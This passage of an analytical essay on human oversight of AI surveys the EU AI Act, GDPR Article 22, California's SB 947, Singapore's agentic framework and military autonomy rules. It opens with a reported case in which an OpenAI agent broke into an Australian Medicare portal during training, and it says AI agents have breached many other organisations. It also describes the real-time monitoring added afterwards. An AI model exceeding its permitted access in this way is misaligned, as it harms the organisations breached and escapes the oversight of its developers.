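OpenAI and Services Australia could each have stopped the access, but neither noticed it in time. The access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI found it on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing what its models had done during training. The company told the government 30 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing an address that researchers use to report security flaws. Staff reportedly checked that address once a day. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* says that the message then took several days to reach the national cyber security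 centre. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that without the company's email the breach "might not have been discovered".

The case was public by 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and apologised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Kwon said the company had waited to inform people because it wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information".

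KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why nobody had contacted ministers directly, he said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical people to tell. They had treated the breach as a fault to repair, whereas the Australian government thought it was owed an account of what a company's agent had done on its systems. That expectation is closer to what Kiener means by answerability.

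Kwon gave such an account in his testimony, explaining the delay and describing precautions. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in an unintended way. He said this had allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about a separate breach within 48 hours, compared with 84 days for the Medicare breach. He described the Medicare breach as an accident. That may be a fair excuse for the agent's conduct, but not for the month in which people at OpenAI knew about the breach and told nobody in the government.

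The breach was not a one-off. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents, and it has been searching about 50 petabytes of records for others. Nobody can calculate a rate from this unless OpenAI also says how many runs it searched and how many breaches the search would miss. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case involving Australian government sites. That is reassuring about those sites, but less so about Anthropic's agents in general, which have broken into other organisations' systems.

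No one is likely to face a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law. It also quotes the federal police as saying they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which is not a finding that no crime took place. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including a proposed offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model. A prosecutor would then have to show only that the company had neglected reasonable precautions, not that anyone there intended or foresaw what the agent did.

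## What laws and military policies require

Australia's proposed offence would punish a company for failing to take reasonable steps, but it does not specify whether those steps include having a person approve what a model does. Other rules address that person's role directly, but they differ over which decisions they reserve for people, what the person in charge must be able to do, and who is liable if something goes wrong.

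### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of products such as medical devices. Others are standalone systems used for listed purposes, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The list also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, and the Act's preamble mentions housing assistance. An English council is outside the EU, but the Act would probably cover a Dublin council that used such a system to let flats.

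Article 14 is addressed to providers, the companies that develop a system. They must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page then lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

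- Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults. A housing officer would need to know, for example, that it sometimes misreads handwritten letters.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. The officer should realise that "best on waiting time" refers to recorded waits, which Scheme 1 resets.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. She could reject all 20 schemes.
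- Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. If it stopped halfway through sending 25 offers, a safe state might mean that no two families held an offer of the same flat.

An officer can have all five of these abilities without using any of them. She must be able to reject Scheme 1, but the article doesn't require her to read it. Only the article's last paragraph, on remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, reserves a decision for people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas could get an innocent person detained.

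The point about automation bias is probably the weakest of the five. A provider might claim to meet it with an on-screen warning, but people in Shaw and Nave's experiments got better at rejecting wrong answers when they had money at stake and immediate feedback. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act uses "automation bias" to mean trusting AI outputs too much. Reviewers can also trust a system too little, as the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did, and a warning against too much trust could make such reviewers' decisions worse.

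The first ability matches the part of the tracing condition that concerns understanding, but Article 14 has no counterpart to the part that concerns responsibility. Article 26 comes closer by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, a council could still argue that it had met this requirement if it gave the officer one hour for 20 schemes.

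Authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching these duties, though each EU country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. A family that lost a flat could demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but would have to seek compensation under other laws. If the council used a general chatbot that nobody had sold for housing to decide who gets a flat, it could also count as the provider under the Act. The provider's duties would then transfer to the council, which may know very little about how the model works.

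None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. Those standards matter because a provider could prove "effective" oversight with a checklist, or by testing whether real officers notice a bad scheme. In the meantime, organisations still have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

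### When a recommendation counts as a decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reserves more decisions for people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The original text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

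The word "solely" seems to offer an easy way round the rule by having somebody sign. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks. SCHUFA did not lend money or refuse loans, but the court ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if banks give it a determining role in granting credit (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the EU court relied on the German court's finding that lenders draw "strongly" on the scores.

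This reasoning applies to advice as well as to the final signature, and it makes the company that produces the score responsible for complying with Article 22. If a Dublin officer signed the top-ranked scheme every month, a family could argue that the ranking had decided their case. The argument might fail, because SCHUFA scored individuals and a scheme is a set of rules for 40 families. It would also be hard to prove without a log of what the officer read, because the top-ranked scheme may have been the best one each time.

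Under Article 22, even a permitted automated decision also can't normally rely on sensitive data, including health data, without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. That protects disabled applicants from software that marks them down for being disabled. It wouldn't have stopped Scheme 1, whose rules never mention disability, and it could make it harder for an agent to keep a family's place in the queue on the grounds that one of them can't climb stairs.

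People can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR, a right the AI Act does not give them. In 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. But a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

The English council comes under the UK's own version. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* reproduces its test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate people from their data. This wording is better than "solely" alone because it makes what the officer did in her five minutes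 relevant. But it doesn't say how much involvement is enough, so a court would have to decide whether reading the first page of one scheme counts.

### Firing people in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the result. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) lists personnel files, examples of the employee's work and witness interviews as possible evidence. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

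Unlike Article 14, SB 947 requires the reviewer to act. If the reviewer is unsure, the dismissal is blocked, whereas usually the system's answer would stand. This might help with the problem Marcoccia and colleagues found, that people with AI advice almost stop saying "I don't know".

This corroboration may be weak, though, because the reviewer can use the data behind the system's output instead of other evidence. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer because its records show that her scanner was idle for three hours. A manager who checks those records will find the same gap and may never learn that the scanner was broken. An interview with a colleague would reveal this, but the law doesn't require one.

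Employers must tell dismissed staff in writing that they relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated its output. Staff can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. Once somebody has shown that an employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer cannot just claim that it was only one factor among several. It must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

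The penalty is $500 per violation, which is small compared with most salaries, although a court can also award punitive damages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Earlier drafts, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let workers sue for damages themselves. The law doesn't cover hiring or promotion, although a bill of the same name that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

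The law's definition may also exclude some generative systems. It covers software that issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". A four-page assessment of the packer that makes no recommendation might not count, even if any manager who read it would dismiss her.

### Singapore's checkpoints for agents

A person can review each dismissal, but AI agents take too many steps for a person to review every one. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026 by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, states that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. It asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance, much as a normative agenda would, and to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its examples are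 deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount.

An obvious checkpoint for the council is just before an offer letter goes out. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, adds that human involvement should scale with the complexity of the task. But sending an offer is one of the agent's simplest tasks and is among the hardest to reverse, so complexity is a poor guide here.

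Under the framework, organisations should also regularly audit whether human oversight still works. In May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published a revised version, which adds that organisations should monitor how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. Response times are useful, since an officer who approves a letter every three seconds can't be reading each one. Override rates are harder to interpret, for the same reason as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, and the council would learn more from planting mistakes.

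The framework is voluntary and carries no penalties. It recommends that organisations agree responsibilities in writing with their staff and suppliers, which would help if a family missed out and the officer and the software company blamed each other. But each organisation chooses its own checkpoints, so a council in a hurry could decide that offer letters are routine and don't need one.

### Human judgment over weapons

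The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so armed forces work under separate rules. The main one in the United States is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive sets conditions for developing autonomous weapons but does not require that a person choose each target. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. Some defences against incoming missiles are exempt if a person supervises them, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

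In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon. A commander could therefore satisfy the directive by limiting where and when an anti-tank weapon can search, as Wood recommends. But she would not meet Article 36's original demand for meaningful control over individual attacks, because she would not know which vehicles the weapon would hit.

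The American phrase has the advantage that armed forces can apply it to weapons they already have. But it sets no minimum level of judgment, so it would be difficult to show that anyone had breached it. "Meaningful" is also vague, but its supporters at least agree that a person who presses a button without understanding the situation does not have meaningful control.

The directive adds little to existing law on liability. The people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and a commander who orders an unlawful attack can face prosecution. The directive gives harmed civilians no right to compensation.

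### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers. A group of government experts has a mandate to draft elements of an "instrument", which could be a binding treaty or something weaker. The group's working text would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and would restrict the rest, for example by limiting what they target and where and how long they operate. It uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the United States' term, "judgment", with the campaigners' term, "control".

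As of early October 2026, there is no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. The experts' last scheduled session ran from the end of August into September, and the convention's members are due to consider the group's work at a review conference in November. The members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on these weapons and three voted against, but such resolutions aren't binding. The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines. It would bind only the countries that joined, and those most likely to build the weapons might stay out.

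### Anthropic and the US government

Because there is no treaty and the directive is flexible, a supplier's contract can become the strictest limit on how a military uses AI. Anthropic's models were already in use on classified US networks when the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) asked for the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

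In a statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that weapons that choose and attack targets without a person might prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough for this, and that supplying it for such use would endanger American troops and civilians. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making these systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

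The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that it had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, or for mass surveillance, which he described as illegal. He said the department wanted permission for every lawful use and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

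If both statements were accurate, neither side wanted the weapons at that moment, and they were arguing about who should be able to rule them out. The department has the better claim to decide how a country fights, because voters and courts can hold it to account but can't do the same with a supplier. But "lawful" is a looser limit than it sounds, because the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review and the department can change the directive. Anthropic knows more about where its models fail. Tracing requires one person to have that knowledge and also be responsible for the result, and negotiating a contract through public threats is a bad way to achieve that. Test results that the department could check for itself would have been a better basis for the argument about reliability.

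Amodei's statement also listed operational planning among the uses Anthropic supported. So the exception for autonomous weapons would not have stopped a model from drafting a list of targets for a person to approve.

### Software that proposes targets

In April 2024, +972 Magazine cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

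The two accounts contradict each other on how carefully people checked, but in both a person made the final decision, so a rule that requires only that would be met either way. Like the housing officer with her 20 schemes, a commander who picks from three plans may never find out that a fourth would have avoided the hospital.

The definition of an autonomous weapon adds to the difficulty. The American directive and the UN working text both define it as a weapon that engages targets without human intervention. Software that gives an analyst a list of targets is not a weapon by this definition, so it can avoid the senior reviews even if the analyst accepts the whole list. Lawmakers could widen the definition, but a careless version would also cover the spreadsheets and maps that staff officers rely on. Speed is another difficulty. In trials, the Air Force's planning software produced hundreds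 of solutions per problem, and a commander who expects the enemy to have similar tools will be reluctant to spend an hour reading through the solutions.

The law of war offers a better model than rules about the last step. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. (The United States has not joined the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.) This duty covers the analysts as well as the commander, and the time they take to verify targets can be measured. If checking a target properly takes 20 minutes, an analyst can check three an hour. At 20 seconds each, she could approve 180. An army with ten analysts on eight-hour shifts could cap the software's list at 240 targets a day and discipline anyone who approved more. The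 cap would keep the number of targets the software generates from determining how fast analysts work, though it wouldn't reveal the plans that the software left out. What counts as "feasible" would also remain open to argument, particularly under fire.

### Does a duty to oversee make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks many rules of this kind do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government software. He argues that people can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to the software's bad advice and override its good advice. If the oversight doesn't work, he says, requiring it gives governments a reason to adopt software they should have rejected, and shifts the blame for its failures from the agencies and companies that chose it to the staff who operate it.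 A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

Much of the later evidence on human review supports the first argument. The second is harder to test because nobody can observe which systems a government would have bought without an oversight rule. It is plausible in the council's case, where a manager who doubted the software might still approve the purchase because "an officer signs everything off".

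Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he would require an agency to justify publicly why the software is appropriate at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before anyone uses it. Under that rule, the council would have to test whether its officers catch planted mistakes before it could cite their signatures as a safeguard.

The best reply is that catching errors is only one of the things a person is there to do. Reviewers in most experiments see the same information as the system, so they can add little except attention, which people are bad at sustaining. A family that contests a decision brings new information. The officer may learn from a phone call that the lift is broken, which isn't in any of the files, and act on it. Article 22's right to human intervention works this way, and studies of people silently approving a machine's answers aren't evidence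 against it. Singapore's audits and California's ban on uncorroborated results also go some way towards requiring proof.

This is a better argument for a right to be heard than for a stop button. It also depends on families knowing they can complain and having the time to do it, and many won't. A council could run the test Green demands and also keep the phone line. If it could fund only one before buying the software, it should fund the test, because a bad result might persuade it not to buy.
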